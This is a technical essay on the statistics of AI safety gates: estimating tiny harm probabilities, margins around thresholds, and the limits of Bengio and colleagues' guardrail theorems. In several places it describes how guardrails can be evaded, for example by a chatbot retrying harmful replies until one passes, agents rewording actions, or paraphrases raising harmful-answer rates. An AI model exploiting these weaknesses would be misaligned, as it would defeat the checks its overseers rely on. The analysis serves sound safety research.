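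If the errors on the 200 actions were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 200 being underestimates would be 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. Bengio and colleagues make a similar calculation for a chatbot that could cause severe psychological harm to 100 users. The harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 replies in total. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the probability of a predictor making all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the number illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

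A neural network's errors are far from independent, because the same weights produce all its predictions. A single change to the network's final layer can divide every small probability by 1.4, which flips the decision on the same 200 actions. Training and calibration checks should catch this error easily, because harm would be 40% more common than predicted at every low score. Rounding to whole percentages wrongly allows 250 actions and is harder to catch, because it leaves calibration error at zero and adds very little to the loss. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the rarity estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

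The argument is therefore more convincing for some harms than for others. Rounding lets through whichever actions are near the cutoff, and these are unlikely to add up to an escape plan. But if the harm is a large number of small accidents, any set of borderline actions will contribute to it, so one shared error is enough to cause it.

The coordination can also come from outside the predictor. In the chatbot example, suppose the chatbot can try up to 1,000 different harmful replies at each turn until one passes. With the same 1% error rate and independence assumption, the probability that it gets a harmful reply through at all 10,000 turns is about 65%, instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their theorem.

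Flaws in the data could also cause such errors. A reader commenting on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that mismatches between a system's world model and reality could act like persistent goals, even in a system with no hidden goals. The theorem doesn't cover errors already built into Pₙ, and the paper assumes that nobody has engineered the data or the prior to steer the answers.

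Experiments can count against the argument more easily than they can confirm it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it, since the search could easily miss rare ones.

A designer can check more directly whether anyone has selected predictors by their consequences. For example, a developer might train 100 predictors and keep the one that lets agents complete the most tasks, which favours permissive errors near the cutoff. This can make the developer almost 100 times as likely to choose a dangerous predictor. If one training run in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ produces a dangerous predictor, the increase makes no practical difference, but if one in 1,000 does, the probability rises to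 nearly 10%.

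## Handling very small probabilities of catastrophe

If the loss from an allowed harm rises from 99 units to 999,999, and the loss from a needless refusal stays at 1, the gate's threshold falls from 1% to one in a million. A prediction error that hardly matters at the 1% threshold can then be hundreds of times larger than the new threshold.

### Additive and relative error

Suppose a developer guarantees that the prediction q is never more than 0.001 away from the probability p. If the risk threshold t is 0.1, the prediction is enough to decide every case except those where q is between 0.099 and 0.101. If t is 0.000001, even a prediction of zero is compatible with p = 0.001, which is a thousand times the threshold. A high enough prediction can still show that an action is too risky, but no prediction can show that it is safe enough.

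Bengio and colleagues state their accuracy results in additive terms. They assume that, with enough training, the Predictor's error falls below some δ on nearly all queries and that δ shrinks towards zero. A user can then conclude that the posterior is below a threshold h whenever the prediction is below h − δ. For a threshold of one in a million, δ must be smaller than one in a million. Queries where the error exceeds δ must also be rare. If they make up one in 10,000 queries, they alone could contribute an average risk of up to 0.0001, 100 times the threshold.

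Relative error is more informative here. Allowing an action has an expected loss of bp, so a prediction of p/10 hides nine tenths of it. For p = 10⁻⁵ the expected loss is about 10 units, and a prediction of 10⁻⁶ implies about 1. The regret formula can also be written in terms of a ratio. Since a + b = a/t,

regret of a flip = a × |p/t − 1|.

Wrongly allowing an action has a regret of 9 units when p is ten times the threshold t, and 99 units when p is a hundred times t. Wrongly refusing an action has a regret of 0.9 units when p is a tenth of t, and can never have a regret above 1. When t is one half, the two kinds of mistake have the same maximum regret, because p/t can't exceed 2. When t is one in a million, underestimating p can do far more damage than overestimating it.

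Log loss barely penalizes understating a very small probability. Reporting 10⁻⁸ when the true probability is 10⁻⁵ adds only about 0.00006 nats to the expected loss. About 1,500 of these thousandfold errors add as much as reporting 0.3 for a single action whose true probability is 0.5.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

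p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio. A thousandfold underestimate scores 992 and a thousandfold overestimate 5.9, at any level of p. As a weighted sum of threshold decisions, this loss gives a threshold s the weight 1/s², whereas log loss gives small thresholds a weight of about 1/s.

### How much testing a tiny probability takes

The direct way to measure p is to run many trials and count the harms. With n independent trials, the expected count is np and its standard error is about √(np), so the relative error is 1/√(np). Reaching a relative error of r therefore takes about

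1/(p × r²) trials.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10%, that is 100 million trials, of which about 100 would end in harm.

Showing only that p is below a limit takes fewer trials. If p were 10⁻⁶, the chance of no harm in n trials would be about e^(−n/1,000,000), which falls to 5% at n = 3 million. Three million trials without harm therefore show that p is below one in a million with 95% confidence. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives an exact upper limit for any number of failures, based on the beta distribution. The table applies that limit to this case.

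| Failures observed | Trials needed to show p < 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

At 10,000 actions a day, the gate would need 300 days to review 3 million. A system that is only just safe enough would usually fail the test. Even with p = 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the limit, a system has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million trials without harm. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a p of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is nearly 30 times safer than the claim requires.

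These counts assume independent trials. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step of a language-model agent depends on the steps before it, which breaks this assumption. Suppose the 3 million actions come from 3,000 long runs, and a run goes wrong only if the agent misunderstands its task at the start. The evaluator has then tested for that misunderstanding 3,000 times, not 3 million.

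If a catastrophe requires several steps, testing each step separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start an agent from a prepared state at each of several required milestones. With one milestone and one attempt, its formula gives the same 3 million trials. With four milestones and one attempt at each, it gives 24 tests per milestone, or 96 in total, provided the agent fails them all. The total is so much smaller because four success probabilities of about 3% multiply to one in a million.

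The saving depends on the assumption that the chance of success at each milestone stays within the tested limit whatever has happened before, and the tests can't check this. Suppose a hidden circumstance, such as a leaked administrator password, leads to success at all four milestones together 3% of the time. The risk is then 3% instead of one in a million, and the 96 tests are just as likely to find nothing.

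### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets an evaluator estimate the probability of a rare harm without waiting for rare events, by drawing samples from a substitute distribution in which harm is more frequent. The evaluator weights each harmful sample by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the substitute, and counts each harmless sample as zero. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the probability of harm under the original distribution.

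Suppose a particular harmful output has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the original model and 1% under the substitute. Among 1,000 samples from the substitute, about 10 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0001/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million samples to find 10 harmful ones. However, if the substitute rarely produces some kinds of harmful output, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the data will show the error.

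Wu and Hilton tested this on language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text and estimated the probability that a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

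Two importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another approach extrapolated from the model's internal activations. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by extrapolation. A simple method that fitted a normal distribution did barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

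*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies a weakness in that ranking, using the same benchmark. The importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone estimating an unknown risk does not have. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

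Parulekar and Liu propose a different method, multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with altered copies of those it kept, and repeats. If each round keeps one tenth, six rounds reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The method draws the altered copies from a fitted distribution of activations, so its estimates are wrong if that distribution fits poorly in the tails.

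The best method depended on the penalty for underestimates. When errors in either direction were penalised about equally, multilevel splitting did best for two of the models and nearly tied with extrapolation for the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, extrapolation did best because its errors were mostly overestimates. The regret formula supports using the heavier penalty for a gate with a tiny threshold. An estimate of zero is the worst result for such a gate because it allows the action at any threshold.

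### Rare outputs from chat models

These benchmarks used tiny models and single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from five chat models. The substitute for each model was a copy with a vector added to its internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They also mixed in the original model's probabilities or switched back to the original model partway through an answer, to keep the importance weights from varying too much. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴.

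Testing each request once made the models look much safer than they were. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

The wording of the request mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.19 in the riskiest paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps (the optimizer's curse), but the riskiest paraphrases also produced harmful answers sooner in direct sampling. A tiny probability measured for one wording therefore doesn't show that the risk is small when the next user words the same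 request differently.

Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴. They also relied on an AI judge to decide which answers were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a true rate of 10⁻⁶ would look about 100 times higher. The estimate would also leave out any subtle kind of harm that the judge missed.

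A method that needs no samples could avoid the search for rare inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes such a method, which calculates how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer of a network. The method beat ordinary sampling, but only on simple networks with random, untrained weights.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test cases

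A developer with a few hundred test queries may want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test set:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behaviour.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest p and convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
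3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. It implies that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls to two thirds again with each further tenfold increase, p is 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

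Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. On average, though, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50. They depend on only ten queries and assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, an assumption that fails when users adapt their requests to the model.

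### The chance that the calculation is wrong

People sometimes state probabilities that no number of trials could check. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The safety analysis he had co-written gave no number and concluded there was no significant risk.

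Estimates about AI models can be just as extreme. Angell and colleagues' method estimated the probability that Qwen2.5-7B would answer one request harmfully as exactly zero, and as 14% for a paraphrase of the same request. The format of a prediction also limits how small a risk it can represent. Bengio and colleagues represent each released prediction as a binary number with a fixed number of digits. With 16 digits, the smallest possible value is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so a gate with a threshold of one in a million would need at least 20 digits.

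Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such numbers leave out the largest source of risk. A report that calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, which makes P(X) about 1,000 times the reported figure of 10⁻⁹. Lowering the reported figure to 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change P(X).

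Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that one flaw in a thousand is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though they are trying hard to get simple arithmetic right. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results.

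Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. A 1999 analysis for an American collider, RHIC, put the risk of converting the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have survived to observe the Earth's destruction. RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found and repaired the gap, putting the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

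That case supports the claim that serious arguments contain flaws, but it also shows that a flaw doesn't necessarily mean there is danger. The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), and the worked example doesn't justify the value it uses for that probability. If a flawed argument left a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe instead of one in a thousand, P(X) would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The two sides disagree about who should justify the assumed probability of disaster given a flaw. Ord and colleagues consider it too bold to assume a low value for the Large Hadron Collider without a substantive argument. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises a similar practice in debates about existential risk, where writers give a strong claim a nontrivial probability without much new argument. By that standard, anyone who assumes a 0.1% chance of disaster given a flaw should also justify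 that figure.

Ord and colleagues answer several other objections:

- Doubt about an argument could lower the risk as well as raise it. This is true for moderate probabilities, but when the reported figure is 10⁻⁹ there is far more room above it than below.
- People can predict probabilities below one in a million, or they couldn't run lotteries. Ord and colleagues agree. A lottery also has a low P(X | not A), since even a badly run draw would rarely favour one particular ticket.
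- The argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that with no plausible mechanism for disaster, dropping the pencil and not dropping it seem equally dangerous, so the risks cancel out.
- The argument might itself be flawed. If there is a 90% chance that it is, and reports should be taken at face value, the estimate in the example is still about 10⁻⁷, or 100 times the reported figure.

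*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of the pencil objection known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone blocks any action by claiming that it has a tiny chance of causing a large enough harm. It replies that estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. This reply may be fair in a debate about AI policy, but it doesn't help a gate that evaluates individual actions with risks near one in a million.

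Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies the same reasoning to models. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, most of the remaining doubt should be about the model. The same is true of a gate's predictor. Suppose it has misunderstood one in 1,000 of the actions it scores at 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 of those misunderstood actions does harm. Actions with that score then cause harm at a rate of about 10⁻⁶, which is the threshold, and the rate would be the same if the predictor gave them a lower score.

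A posterior that averages over rival models of the world already allows for some of this doubt, but not for errors in the network that approximates it. Separate lines of evidence can lower the floor. The Large Hadron Collider analysis, for example, used three arguments. The first was that black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. The third was that if black holes could consume the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. A second predictor trained on the same data adds much less to a gate, because the two predictors can share a flaw.

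Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. A designer could test the model's predictions of near misses that happen once in 1,000 actions, which would take thousands of trials instead of millions.

### How small risks add up

If n independent actions each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

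1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 1 − e^(−np) when p is small.

The table shows how quickly the cumulative risk of catastrophe grows at a gate that allows 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing one.

| Actions | Time | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 day | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 days | 63% |
| 3,650,000 | 1 year | 97% |

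A million such actions cause one catastrophe on average, but there is a 37% chance that they cause none. To keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1%, the average risk per action would have to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. Confirming that by testing would take about 1.1 billion trials without harm, which is as many actions as the gate handles in about 300 years.

The total risk can be high even when the risk in each case is low. In their study of harmful requests, Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be large even though no individual query was likely to produce one.

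Independence affects the chance of at least one catastrophe, but not the average number. At one extreme, a million actions might all fail together because of a single hidden fault that has a one-in-a-million chance of existing. The chance of any catastrophe is then one in a million, but if the fault exists there will be a million catastrophes, so the average is one. For n actions that each have probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one never exceeds np, whether or not the failures are independent.

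The risk from repeated attempts grows faster when an agent keeps its progress between them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has failed ten tests at each of four milestones. These results show, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk of the agent completing the whole task is at most 1% over 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but over only 10 attempts if it keeps each milestone it has passed.

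The accumulation of risk over many actions doesn't change the threshold for someone who cares only about average loss. Refusing a million harmless actions loses a million units. Allowing a million actions that each have a 10⁻⁶ probability of catastrophe causes one catastrophe on average, which is also a loss of about a million units. Accumulation does matter to someone who can't accept even one catastrophe, or who has set a limit on the total risk.

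That limit is a value judgement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares it with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, which came from decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. The unit also matters, because a gate that reviews about 417 actions an hour would meet the same hourly limit only if the average risk per action were at most about 2.4 × 10⁻¹².

### The two limits in the Scientist AI design

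Bengio and colleagues use a cutoff, α, to limit how far a single answer may raise the log-odds of harm compared with abstaining. They use a separate limit, A_safe, to cap the increase from running the whole guarded system compared with one that always abstains.

The paper acknowledges that meeting the first limit doesn't guarantee meeting the second. Suppose α is 0.1, and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09. The guardrail releases all of them. If the increases added up, they would total 9, enough to raise the probability of harm from one in a million to 0.8%. This is why the safety argument depends on the assumption that the guardrail would be safe with a perfectly honest predictor.

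One option is to divide A_safe among the answers. An A_safe of 0.69 lets the odds of harm double. Dividing it equally among a million answers leaves 0.0000007 for each, so the predictor would need to detect a change in the odds of less than one part in a million. An online budget would instead deduct each answer's estimated increase from A_safe, leaving more for the few answers with larger increases. Either approach requires a proven link between the increases from single answers and the total increase, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

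The log-odds of a zero probability are infinite, so the design clips probabilities before taking log-odds, raising anything below a small number ε to ε and lowering anything above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The paper doesn't fix a value for ε. The table shows the effect of ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Harm if the system abstains | Harm if it answers | Change in log-odds | Change after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 0 |
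| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the first row, answering makes harm 900 times as likely, but both probabilities are below ε, so the guardrail detects no increase and releases the answer. A million independent answers like this have a 59% chance of causing harm at least once.

Making ε much smaller has the opposite drawback of withholding answers that add very little risk. With ε = 10⁻¹² and α = 0.1, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the risk from 10⁻¹¹ to 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, although a million such answers would raise the total risk by only two in a million.

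The two limits also need different values of ε. Suppose the designer will accept a total risk of 0.0001 over a million answers. Clipping the total at 0.0001 is harmless because it hides only acceptable totals. Clipping each answer's risk at 0.0001 could hide that much risk a million times over, or about 100 harms. An ε of 10⁻¹⁰ per answer would keep the hidden risk within the limit, but the guardrail would then depend on predictions near 10⁻¹⁰, where even a small chance that the predictor is flawed could outweigh the predicted probability.

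## Setting a safety margin around the threshold

A designer who knows the predictor's largest possible error can lower the cutoff by that amount. Suppose |q − p| is never more than δ. Any action with p above t then has q above t − δ, so a gate that refuses whenever q ≥ t − δ never allows such an action.

In the running example, δ = 0.001 gives a cutoff of 0.009. If the predictions are exact, the gate needlessly blocks 50 extra actions a day with p between 0.009 and 0.01. Their average regret is 0.05 units, so the margin adds 2.5 units of regret a day. It also prevents about one harm every two days (50 × 0.0095 = 0.475 a day). If every prediction is instead 0.001 too high, the gate blocks actions with p as low as 0.008, and the total regret is 10 units a day.

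The value lost to a safety margin depends on how many actions lie just below the threshold. If 3,000 actions a day had p = 0.004, a margin of 0.006 would exclude them all and lose 1,800 units a day. The decision log shows roughly how many predictions would fall within a proposed margin.

### When a margin lowers the average loss

Lowering the cutoff by δ has the same effect as adding δ to every prediction, so it reduces average loss only if the predictor tends to understate risk. If every prediction is 0.001 too low, a margin of 0.002 leaves as much regret as no margin, and a larger margin leaves more.

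If the errors are unbiased, any margin increases the average loss. The table assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.001.

| Margin | Wrongly allowed per day | Wrongly refused per day | Regret per day (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 54 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 0.4 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 0.003 | 0.02 | 150 | 25 |

Someone who cares only about average loss should correct any bias and leave the cutoff at t. A margin makes sense if a rule forbids actions with p above t, or if the designer is especially worried about a large total harm. It also makes sense if agents reword their actions until the actions pass, but δ must then be estimated from errors on the actions that passed, not on ordinary traffic.

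### Additive, ratio and log-odds margins

When the threshold t is one in a million, subtracting a margin of 0.001 would make the gate refuse everything, so a bound on the ratio between the true probability p and the predicted probability q is more useful. If p is never more than k times q, the gate can catch every case where p ≥ t by refusing whenever q ≥ t/k. With k = 10, the cutoff is one in ten million.

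Ratio margins suit predictors whose errors multiply. Suppose a predictor multiplies the probabilities of three steps that lead to harm, and each probability could be 10% too low. Then the predicted probability q could be as low as 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 times the true probability p. The cutoff should be 0.0073 for a threshold of 1% and 0.036 for a threshold of 5%. An additive margin of 0.0027 would be enough for the first threshold but much too small for the second.

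For thresholds near 1, a margin works better in log-odds than in probability. Suppose an agent may act only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99. Adding a margin of 0.02 to that probability would give an impossible cutoff of 1.01. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the required odds of success from 99 to 198, which gives a cutoff of about 0.995. At low thresholds, a downward step of the same size in log-odds roughly halves the cutoff.

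A designer can choose between the scales by comparing predictions with event frequencies in several ranges of q and picking the scale on which the gaps are most similar in size.

These margins all require a numerical score. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) notes that many deployed detectors return only a yes/no flag or a coarse severity level. A designer who can't move the cutoff has to change the detector itself, for example by rewriting its instructions.

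### The margin in the Scientist AI design

The Scientist AI design also uses an additive margin. Bengio and colleagues apply it to both ends of a range in Claim 4.18 of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. If the Predictor's error is at most δ and its output lies between l + δ and h − δ, then the posterior, Pₙ, lies between l and h.

The claim allows errors of any size on a fraction of the queries that arise in use, provided that fraction is below β. With β = 0.001, there could be nearly 10 of these exceptions among the gate's 10,000 daily actions. If the gate receives 20 actions a day with p = 0.5, the exceptions could let through almost half of them. Allowing 10 would cause 490 units of regret, about 200 times the regret from the 0.001 margin. The exceptions may also become more common if an agent searches for wordings that get low predictions.

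Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when tested under new conditions. They give no formula for δ or β, so a designer would have to measure them.

The guardrail's cutoff α needs a margin too, because the guardrail limits the increase in log-odds, which is the difference between two predictions. If each log-odds could be wrong by up to 0.03, the difference could be 0.06 too low, so enforcing α = 0.1 requires a cutoff of 0.04. If each could be wrong by up to 0.05, the cutoff would be zero and the guardrail would withhold every answer. Errors that the two predictions share cancel, so the margin could be smaller if the designer can show that most errors are shared.

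### The cautious-hypothesis bound

A fixed δ gives every action the same margin. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a margin that grows when plausible theories disagree about an action. The paper also aims to bound the true probability of harm, P*, whereas a margin for the Predictor's error bounds only Pₙ.

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' predictions can hide a correct warning from a minority. Following the most pessimistic member is safe, but a far-fetched theory could then block almost anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore take each theory's plausibility into account.

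Suppose three theories make these predictions about an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.020 | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.0020 |

The posterior probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.0066, so a gate with a 1% threshold allows the action. The cautious rule selects the theory with the largest product, B, and uses its prediction of 0.02, so the gate blocks the action.

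The guarantee for this rule assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.). With enough data, the true theory then becomes the most probable. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior probability is no higher, so it must predict at least as much harm. In the example, the bound holds if A or B is true but fails if C is true. The theorem doesn't give how much data is needed to rule out such a failure.

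An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its earlier actions affect what it observes later. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction γ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it, then use the highest prediction of harm among them. This rule drops theory C and gives 0.02 when γ = 0.1, but keeps C and gives 0.04 when γ = 0.01.

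If γ is less than η times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds for all actions at all times with probability at least 1 − η. This is because the true theory generates the data, so the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below η times its prior is at most η.

The guarantee can require great caution. If the true theory has a prior of one in 1,000 and η is 5%, γ must be below 0.00005, so a theory with a tiny posterior can be enough to block an action.

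Both results require the true theory to have a positive prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data, so a theory with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the system considers only a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. Its posterior never settles and comes close to certainty in each wrong theory infinitely often. If a gate omits the only theory that predicts a particular harm, even the most cautious of the remaining theories may understate the risk.

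The cautious set can help when records of harm might be wrong. A theory about actual harm and one about recorded harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails. If γ is small enough, the set will probably contain both theories until then, so the gate can refuse an action that would tamper with the records.

#### What the experiment found

The toy experiment with exploding rewards also tested these bounds. It had 1,024 possible hidden lists with equal priors, so a 95% guarantee required γ below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with γ close to zero rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With γ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

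Intermediate values of γ performed much like the ordinary posterior. They sometimes led to less reward and more explosions, and sometimes to more reward and fewer explosions. The rule designed for i.i.d. data was about as conservative as a very small γ, although the experiment violated the rule's assumptions.

In another test, when γ was large, the cautious set overestimated risk more often than the theory guaranteed. But it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true explosion probability was 0.5. Most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions, so the overall share of overestimates was a misleading measure of safety.

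Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists excessive caution among the open problems and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit it. A real guardrail would also have to search for a cautious theory each time it evaluates an action, whereas the toy experiment could check all 1,024 theories.

### Setting the cutoff from labelled data

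With enough labelled outcomes, a designer can choose a cutoff without knowing δ. The designer uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an exact upper limit on the harm rate among labelled actions that pass a proposed cutoff, as in the tests for rare catastrophes. If none of those actions did harm, the designer needs 299 of them to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that this limit holds even though the number of cases that pass is random. Its method can choose among several cutoffs only if they are listed in advance, and there may be none that qualify.

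Like calibration, the limit describes only an average, so many safe actions can offset a few dangerous ones. Suppose 5,000 labelled actions have q below 0.02 and 20 of them did harm. The upper limit on the harm rate is about 0.6%, so a cutoff of 0.02 meets a 1% target. But if 8 of those harms came from the 500 actions with q between 0.01 and 0.02, the harm rate in that range is 1.6%, and refusing those actions would have saved 300 units. The designer should also check the actions just below the cutoff, where there are fewer labels.

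In *Look Before You Restore*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that repairs damaged images and predicts whether each tool will make an image worse. They used five sets of 215 to 229 labelled actions to look for cutoffs that would keep the harm rate below 25% with 95% confidence. Four sets gave cutoffs between 0.46 and 0.66, but no cutoff met the requirement on the fifth.

This is unsurprising given the predictor's errors. In a related test, about 30% of the actions with the lowest predicted risk were harmful, a higher share than predicted. Zhang and colleagues used the cutoffs only as a diagnostic. If a gate's data give no cutoff, the gate should block every action or stay out of use until there is a better predictor or more data.

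#### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a cutoff that keeps the expected rate of allowed harm within a chosen limit. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that operate mobile phones. One model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, and the system carries out actions with scores up to the cutoff. Another model determines whether to cancel a rejected action, ask the user, or have the agent reconsider.

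To set the cutoff, they take n labelled actions and find the highest cutoff for which

(harmful actions allowed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the harm budget.

With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the cutoff can allow up to 9 harmful actions. With fewer than 99 labelled actions, no cutoff meets this budget, because the left-hand side is above 1% even when no harmful actions are allowed.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the labelled and new actions are equally likely to occur in any order. It also holds only on average over the sets of labels a designer might have collected. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that the risk can exceed the budget for a particular set. With 999 independently drawn actions, continuous scores and harms common enough to use up the budget, the true rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of possible sets.

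*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger guarantee that holds for all but a chosen share of sets. For example, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson limit, a cutoff fixed in advance could allow only 4 harmful actions out of 999 instead of 9.

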